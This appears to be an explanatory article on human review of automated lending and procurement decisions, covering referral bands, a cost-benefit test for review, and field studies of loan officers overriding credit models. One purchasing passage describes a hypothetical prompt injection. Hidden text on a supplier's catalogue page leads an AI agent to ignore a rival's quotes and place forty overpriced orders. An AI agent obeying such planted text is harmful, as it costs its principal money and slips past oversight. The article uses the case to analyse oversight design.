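# Human oversight of automated credit and supplier decisions

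## How automated credit and supplier decisions work, and where people review them

Human oversight of automated credit and supplier decisions means that people check, correct or stop software that grants loans, sets credit limits, chooses suppliers or agrees terms with them. In lending, the software is usually a credit model, which estimates how likely an applicant is to repay and turns the estimate into a score or a recommendation. Many of these systems are simple. Credit checks at German banks, for example, still rely mostly on fixed if-then rules, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society. Purchasing software ranges from tools that rank bids to AI agents, which are usually built on a language model and can request quotes and place orders as well as give advice.

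Firms in the same industry differ widely in how many decisions they automate. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) found that among US car lenders, Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost every decision, while Nissan's finance company still decides more than half of its loans by hand. Fifth Third Bank uses human underwriters, the staff who judge credit risk, for all of its loans. These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. Khoei interprets the differences as lasting choices by each lender, trading speed and low cost against flexibility.

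### One loan application

Suppose a car buyer wants to borrow $30,000. In the United States, the dealer usually arranges the loan and sends several lenders at once an application with the buyer's income, rent, address and Social Security number, the details of the car and the proposed terms. Each lender pulls a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records. The report normally includes a FICO score, a widely used US credit score. The lender's software adds a custom score and a few ratios, such as the loan amount as a share of the car's value and the monthly payment as a share of income.

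Developers build the custom score from past accounts. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in an examiners' manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the method in text that dates from March 2007. Developers normally take at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. They look for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad and assign points to each answer. The score is the total. Managers then choose a cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra loans that will go bad. The bank lends at or above the cut-off and refuses below it. Some banks also set a referral band, a range of scores in which a person decides.

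In an invented example, a lender sets a cut-off score of 660 and sends anyone scoring from 640 to 680, such as an applicant at 665, to a credit analyst. The software approves an applicant at 720 and refuses one at 600, and nobody reads either file. Real boundaries are less sharp because the software weighs many factors together. Khoei found that among comparable Nissan borrowers, the chance of an automated decision jumps by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it jumps by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700.

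Applications also reach the analyst when data are missing or contradictory, for instance when the Social Security number does not match the address. The scoring system for mortgages insured by the US Federal Housing Administration returns "Refer" when it lacks enough information, and an underwriter must then collect more documents. The German banks that HIIG studied use a traffic-light system in which green means a loan, red means a refusal, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst. The front-desk staff who meet the customer have no power to decide clear cases.

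The analyst reviews the application, the bureau report and the applicant's history with the lender, and may call the dealer. The analyst then approves the application, refuses it, or approves it on a condition such as a larger down payment. This step is valuable largely because the analyst can consider soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. One adviser told HIIG that he had assumed some parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process their application manually.

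### One purchase

When a factory runs low on protective gloves, someone files a request, and a budget holder or an automated rule approves it. A buyer or the software searches for suppliers and checks whether each firm exists, who owns it, whether it is on a sanctions list, whether it can deliver, and whether the bank account belongs to it. The suppliers that pass send quotes. The buyer scores the quotes on price, delivery time and quality, using weights the organisation has chosen, and the supplier with the best total wins the order. When the gloves and the invoice arrive, the accounts department compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, then pays.

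Errors in these last steps can look small. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of software that reads 1,250.00 on an invoice as 12,500.00, ten times the correct amount. An accuracy measure that counts wrong characters treats this much like a typo in a paragraph of text. The older protection is segregation of duties, which means that no one person or system may do all three of choosing the supplier, approving the purchase and releasing the payment.

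An AI agent can handle purchasing from stock check to order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose agent has a mandate to reorder consumables for up to 50,000 rupees per order. The agent checks the inventory, compares quotes, chooses a supplier based on price and delivery, and places the order. In the example, a supplier's catalogue page contains hidden advice to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. All forty orders could be within the spending cap, because the cap limits the size of each order but not the number of orders.

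### Where a person can stand

Both processes have the same five places for a person.

| Place | In lending | In purchasing | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | An underwriter signs every loan | A buyer signs every order | Errors that the reviewer misses too |
| Handling exceptions | An analyst decides the referral band | A buyer decides on new suppliers or orders above the cap | Confident errors outside the band |
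| Hearing appeals | An officer reconsiders a refusal | A buyer answers a losing bidder | Wrong approvals, and refusals that nobody contests |
| Sampling finished decisions | An auditor rereads some loan files | An auditor rereads some orders | Harm that has already happened |
| Approving the system | A committee accepts the model and its cut-off | A committee sets the agent's mandate | Peculiarities of single cases |

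With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system decides, and a person monitors it and can step in, stop it or reverse a decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. It adds a "human in command", who has authority over what the system is for. For AI agents, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) instead uses a scale of how much is delegated to the agent. In credit, the scale runs from fetching the applicant's data, to recommending terms, to issuing terms that a person has approved, to approving, denying and pricing loans without a person.

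Approving the system matters a great deal, even though it is removed from individual cases, because a badly placed cut-off misjudges every applicant near it. Under the FDIC manual, examiners should expect someone independent of the model's developers to check it before launch and regularly afterwards. Part of that check is back-testing, which compares forecasts with what borrowers later did. If the model works, late payment should become more common as scores get worse.

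Appeals and sampling depend on good records. In an experiment with credit data, Han found that a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An officer who hears that applicant's appeal and has only the new model cannot reproduce or judge the refusal.

Reviewers may accept a system's output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject it even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). HIIG found conditions that could lead to both in the same banks, where some employees did not know whether their system used rules or AI, or what its limits were. Khoei reports that car-loan analysts do not see all the factors behind the automated recommendation. That probably makes their judgement more independent, but it also makes it harder for them to notice a faulty input. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a harsher view from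 Green (2022), who argues that people cannot do the oversight that policies require and that these policies make flawed systems seem legitimate.

### Two errors, one of them hidden

A lender can approve a loan that goes bad, or refuse an applicant who would have repaid. A buyer can pick a supplier who delivers late, badly or not at all, or pass over one who would have done better than the one chosen.

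Lenders find out slowly which of their loans are bad. In Khoei's main sample of US car loans, 1.2% had defaulted after 12 months, 2.9% after 24 and 4.7% after 36. When a lender refuses a good applicant, it has no loan to track. Credit bureau records may later show that the person repaid another lender, but that loan had different terms. Similarly, a factory can't count the defects in gloves from the supplier it rejected, because those gloves never arrive.

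The gap also affects the models. If developers used only approved accounts, they would fit the model to people the bank had already judged safe. They therefore guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved, a procedure called reject inference, so part of the evidence about refusals is assumed. The FDIC's view is that lending to these applicants to find out would cost too much and could do harm.

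Reviewers get the same lopsided feedback. An analyst will probably hear about an approved loan that defaults but will not learn that a rejected borrower would have repaid, so a cautious analyst can look skilled for years.

### When reviewing a decision pays

A simple test puts these pieces together. Reviewing a decision is worth the money if

p·d·L − (1−p)·f·C − r > 0

Here p is the chance that the system is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, and L is the loss a correction avoids, so p·d·L is the average benefit of corrections. The middle term, (1−p)·f·C, is the average loss from reviewer mistakes, where 1−p is the chance that the system is right, f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision, and C is the cost of doing so. Each review costs r.

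In an illustrative example for approvals, stopping a bad loan saves $3,000, turning away a good borrower forfeits $1,500, and a review costs $25.

| | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is wrong (p) | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects it (d) | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of overturning a correct decision (f) | 3% | 10% |
| Benefit of corrections | $15 | $360 |
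| Cost of wrong overrides | about $45 | $120 |
| Cost of the review | $25 | $25 |
| Result per review | loses about $55 | gains $215 |

In 10,000 clear cases, the reviewer would fix 50 errors and create 297, so the reviews would lose money even if they were free. In 10,000 borderline cases, the reviewer would fix 1,200 errors and create 800, which explains why lenders have people review cases in the referral band.

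*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard version of the calculation, which omits the middle term because it assumes that the reviewer never errs. In that version, a case deserves review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. Here that threshold is $25 divided by $3,000, or 0.8%, so a lender who followed it would review the clear cases and believe that each review earned $5. Counting the reviewer's mistakes in clear cases raises the break-even chance of a fault to about 4.5%.

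Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove a related condition in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*: review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. Their data concern river temperatures, but the proof does not depend on the subject. In their test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, which is difficult for someone who sees only the hard cases. They also found that the model's own confidence was an adequate guide to which cases to send. A more complex estimate of risk ranked the errors slightly better but led to higher costs. This supports using a simple rule, such as reviewing cases within a band around the cut-off, as long as conditions do not change much.

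Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between automated and manual car loans in stable times, near the score thresholds where the two could be compared. After the pandemic began, the automated loans did worse. In the terms of the test, p had risen, but the scores did not reflect the increase. Lenders that used both methods moved some loans to human underwriters, but only modestly, because the underwriters had little spare time.

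The cost of a review, r, should include the scarce time it takes up. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay each review causes for everything else in the queue, and concludes that cases below a certain risk are not worth checking. Yu and colleagues show that a team that cannot review every case that passes the test should start with those that have the largest expected savings, so each further review saves less.

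For AI agents, the test needs a correction because it treats each decision separately, and an unnoticed error can repeat, as with the forty orders. Darapaneni and colleagues model this by making the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one of their examples, an unreviewed action does expected harm worth 80% of the cost of a review, so no action would be worth reviewing on its own. When the model includes the spread of errors, the lowest-cost policy is to review about 92% of actions. They stress that nobody has measured how fast errors spread in a real deployment, so the example supports reviewing more actions but not any particular percentage.

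Estimating d and f requires records that few organisations would have without deliberately collecting them. Lonkar proposes logging four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or escalates an unclear case. Without such a log, having a human checkpoint is not evidence of safety. Even the log is not enough for refusals, because the right answer remains unknown.

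The test also includes only the organisation's own gains and losses. For borderline refusals, with the same chances but the two costs swapped, rescuing a good applicant earns the lender $1,500 and letting in a bad one costs it $3,000. The review loses $85, but that figure leaves out what the loan was worth to the applicant. Some laws require human review of certain decisions regardless of this calculation, so Darapaneni and colleagues treat legal duties as fixed limits on an agent's autonomy.

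The average error rate, p, also doesn't show which applicants bear the errors. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases overall may be wrong in 0.5% of cases for nine-tenths of applicants and in 5.5% for the remaining tenth. Reviewers who see one file at a time are unlikely to notice this difference, so someone has to compare outcomes across groups. Wrongly refused applicants have no repayment record for the credit they were denied, so for these errors the comparison has to rely on approval rates and reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid.

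## A small-business lender that used people, then AI, then both

Measuring what a reviewer adds requires a record of what the software alone would have done. A company in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, keeps such a record for its loans to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the credit model's recommendation with the loan officer's decision on 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024.

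From 2016 to 2020, the company's loan officers decided every application. From 2021 to mid-2023, a credit model decided alone. Since then, the model has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the decision.

### Why the lender brought people back

Chinese regulators capped the interest rate that the company could charge at 24%. Before the cap, the model could accept risky borrowers at rates high enough to cover expected losses. The cap limited this, so telling good risks from bad ones became more important. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small firms, for which soft information was presumably more useful.

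Other lenders have reached new clients without more soft information. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that US banks that use more AI lend significantly more to distant firms, about which they have less soft information.

Chen and colleagues' study of the Zhejiang case shows how officers changed the model's recommendations on the same applications, and when those changes seemed profitable. It does not show that bringing people back raised profits, because it does not compare the three periods, and the interest cap, the clients and the staff all changed between them. The officers who joined in 2023 came from other lenders and were not the ones who had made the decisions before 2021.

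### From application to decision

A customer officer helps the business owner apply and collects the firm's financial statements. The model combines these with more than 20,000 variables from the central bank's credit registry, data sellers and records of personal spending. It then recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term.

The company assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer then approves or refuses the loan, sets the terms, and must write down the reasons and any new information. An approval opens a credit line, which borrowers draw on four times on average. Every application has a human in the loop, and there is no referral band.

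Officers often depart from the model. It had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, officers granted 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the model recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months. In a quarter of the loans, the officer granted at least five times the model's amount. Algorithm aversion is therefore a more plausible problem than automation bias, which is unlikely to be the main one. One officer told the researchers that people with ten years' experience judge better than the model.

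### Measuring what the officer adds

Chen and colleagues calculate the officer's contribution to each loan as follows:

Contribution (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − modelled profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent

Profit is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. The profit on the officer's loan is real, but the profit on the AI's terms is an estimate because the company never made that loan. If the model recommended half as much credit as the officer granted, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it in the same pattern. For applications the model would have refused, they assume the company would have lent the money elsewhere at the previous month's average rate.

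In one example, the model recommended lending up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved up to 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933. On the model's terms, the borrower would have drawn 50,000 and the company would have earned 3,491. The larger loan more than made up for the lower rate, so the company earned 2,442 yuan more on the officer's terms, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

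Across all the loans, profit averaged 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 on the model's, a gain of 1,044 yuan, or about 9%. The officers' contribution averaged 0.21% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. The officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, so the gain would come to roughly 830,000 yuan per officer per year, before deducting the officer's salary.

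Loan size matters most. Differences between the officer's amount and the model's explain more than a third of the variation in contributions. Once the researchers account for amount, rate and term, reversing a refusal has no separate effect on profit. Much of what the study counts as good judgement is therefore a willingness to lend more to people who then repay.

The measure also penalises caution heavily. If every yuan lent earns 8%, an officer who lends 200,000 yuan where the model recommended 50,000 earns 16,000 instead of 4,000, a contribution of 6%. If the two loan amounts are reversed, the officer earns 4,000 instead of 16,000, a contribution of −24%. The more cautious officer may have been right that the borrower could not afford the larger loan, but the calculation assumes that the borrower would have repaid it just as well. This probably explains some of the lopsidedness in the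 results, which range from about −24% to +11% after the researchers trimmed the extremes.

### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

To find soft information, three research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, and a language model trained on the results sorted the rest. The researchers measured the other influences indirectly, from company records. The table converts their estimates into yuan per 100,000 lent. The last column compares each effect with the standard deviation of contributions.

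| Influence | Sign of it in the records | Share of loans | Change in contribution | Share of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Relatives may help to repay | 13% | +460 | 7.5% |
| | Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 | 7.1% |
| | Long written comment | 25% | +366 | 5.9% |
| | Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +219 | 3.6% |
| | Officer discusses business prospects | 14% | +215 | 3.5% |
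| Hometown tie | Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −998 | 16.2% |
| Weak monitoring | Customer officer works in a remote province | 13% | −596 | 9.7% |
| Pressure to meet targets | Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41% | −700 | 11.4% |
| Algorithm aversion | Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 | 23.8% |
| | Officer requests documents the model has already processed | 18% | −481 | 7.8% |
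| Fatigue | Approval in the busiest hours | 26% | −233 | 3.8% |
| | Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −385 | 6.2% |

None of these effects is large next to the overall spread. Together they explain only about 3% of the variation in contributions.

The comments show what the interviews add. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen over two years mainly because of work on the family homestead, which was now finished. A credit registry would show the increase but not the reason. Interviews may also remain more informative than written loan requests as borrowers use generative AI. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that generative AI makes borrowers' requests read more alike, so lenders learn less from them.

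Hometown ties, weak monitoring and pressure to meet targets are agency problems, in which the officer's interests differ from the lender's. Officers may go easy on borrowers from their hometown. They are also supposed to visit customer officers to check that they do not misrepresent applications, but trips to remote provinces take time. The company deliberately puts pressure on officers by showing approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, so they can see when they are falling behind. Officers who were behind on their targets added less to profits.

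The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Chen and colleagues infer it partly from the borrower's other loans, because models are good at complicated cases that depend on hard information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) had found that a model processes such information substantially better than loan officers do. But borrowers with several loans may be less profitable. Chen and colleagues reply that subtracting the modelled profit removes differences between borrowers, but it removes only differences that add the same sum to both profits. If an officer doubles the model's amount at the same rate, the same change contributes 4% on a loan that earns 8% and 1% on a loan that earns 2%. Similarly, an officer who asks for documents again may distrust the applicant rather than the model.

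Fatigue has a small effect in Zhejiang, but there is separate evidence of it at a bank. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied one month of requests to change the terms of business loans. An algorithm had already handled about 65,000 simple requests, and 30 officers decided 26,501 of the harder ones, averaging 46 a day each. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about 32% in the early afternoon. Approval rates recovered later in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall estimate that if officers had approved requests all day at their early-morning rate, the bank would have collected about $509,000 more from that month's cases. The bank did not record when officers took breaks, so the link to fatigue is indirect.

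Tired officers can also misread soft information. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) reports that relying on it led to worse loans at a credit union when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. A lender that adds interviews without adding staff could therefore lose the benefit it wanted from them.

### When loan quality began to count

At first, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans they approved mattered a lot. On 1 July 2024, it began weighing the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months equally. Chen and colleagues estimated the influences separately for each half of the year, again in yuan per 100,000 lent.

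| Influence | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Business prospects | +22 | +466 |
| Family support | +204 | +787 |
| Hometown tie | −1,569 | −306 |
| Remote customer officer | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has other loans | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Repeated request for documents | −353 | −737 |
| Busiest hours | −1 | −603 |
| Around holidays | −221 | −846 |

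Soft information became more valuable, and losses linked to hometown ties and remote customer officers shrank. Officers with a stake in repayment had more reason to listen carefully and less reason to do favours.

The other losses grew. Being behind on approvals did more damage, perhaps because officers now had to protect their default rate while still trying to approve enough loans. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended more on quality, and that careful decisions tired them more. The change was clear in the busiest hours but too uncertain around holidays to support much of a conclusion.

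The new policy may not have caused all of this. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers, which could also have reduced favours and misrepresentation. The officers had also gained six months of experience with the model. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the average contribution rose, so it is unclear whether the policy helped overall.

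### How far the estimates hold

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) objects most strongly to the assumption that the borrower would default equally often on the officer's terms and on the model's. If an officer grants far too much credit and the borrower defaults because of it, the calculation counts the model's smaller loan as a default too, which understates the damage from the officer's worst mistakes.

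Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 15,513 loans without a default, which the company defines as a payment more than 10 days late. Most results held, but this check excludes 16% of the loans, including those where bad judgement would be easiest to see. Another check assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount up to whatever limit they had, and only six of the twelve influences remained statistically significant. When the researchers explained the actual profit instead of the difference between profits, the effect of hometown ties fell to zero.

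Four influences held up in every check: explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flows, remote customer officers, pressure to meet targets, and borrowers' other loans. The first three are fairly good evidence about reviewers, but the fourth may partly reflect the borrowers, for the reason given above.

Liu recommends using real outcomes, such as days late or principal repaid, and letting the risk of default vary with the terms. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used actual defaults at LendingClub, a US lending platform that randomly picks some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those whom staff verified paid higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's estimate. This is stronger evidence that reviewers can notice risks the software misses, although Woo and colleagues think some of the increase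 may simply reflect caution. In Zhejiang, by contrast, officers mostly lowered rates.

The lack of data on refusals is harder to correct for. Chinese data protection rules bar the company from keeping information on rejected applicants, so the sample includes only approvals. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse someone the model would approve. If so, the officer and the model would both have refused most of the missing applicants, and the officer adds nothing in those cases.

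Liu accepts this argument for the average contribution but not for the separate influences. An officer may approve a loan after hearing about a supportive son but refuse one after hearing about a family quarrel, and the refused loan never enters the data. The estimates for soft information are therefore probably too high. The estimates for agency problems may be too low, because the missing refusals probably come from stricter officers. Liu suggests counting how often officers refuse applicants whom the model would approve. He sees little cause for concern if the rate is below 5%, but at 20% to 30% the results would need much stronger caveats.

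### What profit leaves out

Many borrowers benefited when officers began making decisions again. The officers lent to thousands of people whom the model would have refused, usually at lower rates than it recommended. But the rules that protect rejected applicants' data make it hard to check whether officers refused some groups unfairly.

Soft information can be unfair, because an applicant with solvent children or a well-placed acquaintance has more to offer in an interview than someone equally likely to repay who has neither. Heavy workloads can make this worse. In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when workloads rose at a major bank in China, loan officers became more likely to reject poorer applicants quickly and to accept very well-off ones without careful review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides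 by lenders are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage.

The way software presents its advice may reduce such gaps. Chen, Dong and colleagues found in *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* that differences in loan terms between local and non-local borrowers shrank substantially when officers started from an algorithm's decision and made only modest changes. Giving officers a credit score as advice had no visible effect. The Zhejiang officers also start from a full recommendation, but they depart from it so widely that it is uncertain whether the gaps shrink there too.

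Profit also depends on how the company collects its debts. If a borrower does not pay and cannot be reached, collectors may contact the borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company usually recovers at least the principal. A loan can therefore count as a success for the officer who approved it even if the borrower could not afford it.

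## Field experiments on overriding a credit model

The researchers in Zhejiang had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the model's terms. In a field experiment, researchers can avoid the need for such estimates by randomly choosing which lenders may change a model's recommendations. The other lenders' results then show what would have happened without the changes.

In one experiment, suppliers that could adjust a model's credit limits had fewer late payments than suppliers that could not. In another, evaluators and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either did alone. But when a large US car lender sent half its applications to software and half to people, the software's loans earned more and defaulted less often.

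### A slider for suppliers that lend

A supplier that lets customers pay after delivery is lending to them, an arrangement called trade credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that give trade credit and buy credit scores from a platform called Credit2B. The average company had more than 7,000 borrowers. The platform uses a neural network to estimate whether a customer will pay on time, then turns the estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. Trade credit carries no interest rate, so the company decides only how much to lend.

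Many employers limited how far staff could depart from the recommended credit line, and most required the platform's report to approve a loan. On 30 November 2018, about half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider that changed the line in the report itself. The platform told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other companies saw only the model's figure, and neither group knew about the experiment.

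Costello and colleagues compared the change in the slider group with the change in the control group over the same months. The gap between the recommended and the actual loan increased by 18% more in the slider group. Total lending did not change detectably, but companies made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit from the safest customers towards riskier ones. Late payment nevertheless fell by 13% more than in the control group, and the chance that a loan went to a collection agency also fell more.

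Almost all of the improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, presumably because the model had little data about them. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Late payment got worse among customers with many lenders. Costello and colleagues suggest that companies accepted more risk to win sales, and orders grew by 68% more in the slider group. That growth is hard to reconcile with the lack of change in total lending. The figure also relies partly on borrowers' projections, and the order data do not show whether the growth came from the contested customers.

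The results cover only two months after the change. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from loan balances. They chose the groups of borrowers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although earlier theory guided most of the choices. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

The control group involved some human discretion. Actual loans differed from the recommended lines by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The experiment let staff intervene without requiring them to review thousands of customers, so they could concentrate on those they knew something about.

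### Software against people at a car lender

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares automated and human underwriting at one of the ten largest US car lenders. The lender launched automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. Each application had an equal chance of going to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

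The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%, and were 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so this lender's customers were risky. The software's loans also had annual interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher.

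Underwriters did especially badly just below one of the lender's limits. A high-risk customer who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Just below 125%, an underwriter could offer a competitive price and was more likely to win the deal from other lenders. The borrowers underwriters accepted in this range had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. After 36 months, the default rate on the software's loans in the same range was 8 percentage points (38%) lower. The likely cause is an agency problem, similar to the pressure to meet approval targets in Zhejiang.

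In the 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines*, people performed about as well as software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky loans and on complex ones, whose outcomes are hard to predict from the application. This may explain why Khoei found no significant difference in default rates at other car lenders in stable times. It also complicates the case for a referral band, because a borderline application can be as hard for the underwriter to judge as for the software.

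The comparison covers only the loans each side made, not the applicants each side refused or the deals it lost to competitors. A higher interest rate, for instance, raises the profit on each loan but may drive some customers away.

### Why the results are compatible

Costello and colleagues tested letting people change a model's recommendations, while Jansen and colleagues tested replacing people with software. Someone who makes worse decisions than a model can still improve the model's decisions, as long as they step in only when they have information it lacks.

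Suppose that, of 1,000 applications, a model gets 900 right and a reviewer working alone gets 800 right, including 50 of the 100 that the model gets wrong. The reviewer is then wrong on 150 applications that the model gets right, so the two disagree on 200.

- If the reviewer overrides the model in all 200, the lender gets 800 decisions right.
- If the reviewer never overrides, it gets 900 right.
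- If the reviewer overrides only in the 50 cases where the model is wrong, it gets 950 right.

A lender can learn from results like those of Jansen and colleagues that the reviewer should not replace the model, but not whether the reviewer can find the 50 cases.

The suppliers probably had a better chance than the car lender's underwriters of finding facts that are in no database. A supplier sees a customer's orders every month and may visit its premises, so it can learn such facts even about a small private firm. A car lender that buys its loans from dealerships has much less contact with the borrower. Its complex loans may be hard to assess because many figures interact, and software is better than people at that task.

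Liu's 2020 study of a Chinese small-business lender shows how people mishandle such figures. Liu had all the hard information the loan officers saw, and the lender assigned borrowers to officers at random. A machine learning model found 147 variables strongly related to repayment, but each officer used only 25 to 56. The officers also mostly added up the effects of separate variables, while the model picked up combinations of variables. When Liu used the model to give larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay, the lender's estimated profit rose by at least 38%.

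The officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a very large drop in an accounting item, and approved loans that were too small. Such figures appeared for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not. If, for illustration, 10% of all borrowers default, then only about 16% of those with an alarming figure default.

But the same figures helped the officers decide where to ask questions. Liu describes them as red flags. A jump in cash flow, for example, might reflect a growing business or a one-off payment, and a phone call can settle which. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Zhejiang records, where officers added more to profits when their comments explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. Liu also trained a model on the decisions of the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it outperformed both the officers and the original model.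 Officers who see an unusual figure therefore have good reason to call the borrower rather than cut the loan on the figure alone.

### How visible reasons made overrides better

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied how reviewers can find cases where an algorithm is wrong. In their field experiment, evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The four conditions differed in whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the benefit varied between conditions.

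Lu explains the mechanism in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. When evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, they could check whether those factors were consistent with each other and with the application, and sometimes they were not. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper credit but lists a steady income and no missed payments among its most important factors. Evaluators who noticed such a contradiction were much more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and these disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision.

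Seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose better cases in which to disagree with the model, but did not make them disagree much more often. In the example of 1,000 applications, suppose the reviewer overrides the model in 60 of the 200 cases on which they disagree. If the reviewer picks these at random, about 15 overrides will be right and 45 wrong, and the lender will get 870 decisions right. If contradictions help the reviewer choose better, so that 40 overrides are right and 20 wrong, the lender will get 920 decisions right with the same override rate of 6%.

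The example also suggests why frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Once a reviewer has dealt with the clearest contradictions, the model is usually right in the disagreements that remain. Wang and colleagues found that differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. A reviewer's disagreement with the model is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

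In the interview, Lu says the main benefit was fewer refusals of applicants who would have repaid, with no significant increase in risky approvals. This result matters to applicants because a lender that judges its reviewers only by defaults would miss it.

A machine's explanations may not help evaluators unless they also have enough information to check them. According to *1 + 1 > 2?*, a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators added nothing when they had only extensive information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone. They connected newly available details with others they had overlooked, and some of these corrected the machine's mistakes.

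Oversight also depends on reviewers being willing to look at explanations of a model's recommendations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders and found that they avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. The effect faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details, so some participants probably preferred not to learn that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory.

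### When people leave the largest errors alone

Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that people were more likely to correct small errors than to stop very bad decisions. Human review is often justified on the opposite assumption, that a person may miss small errors but should stop a very bad decision. In 2021, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

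The students were less likely to correct estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones. When they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for advice from the model. Being able to adjust the estimate raised the share of students who chose the model over the human advice by 7 percentage points, from about 66%.

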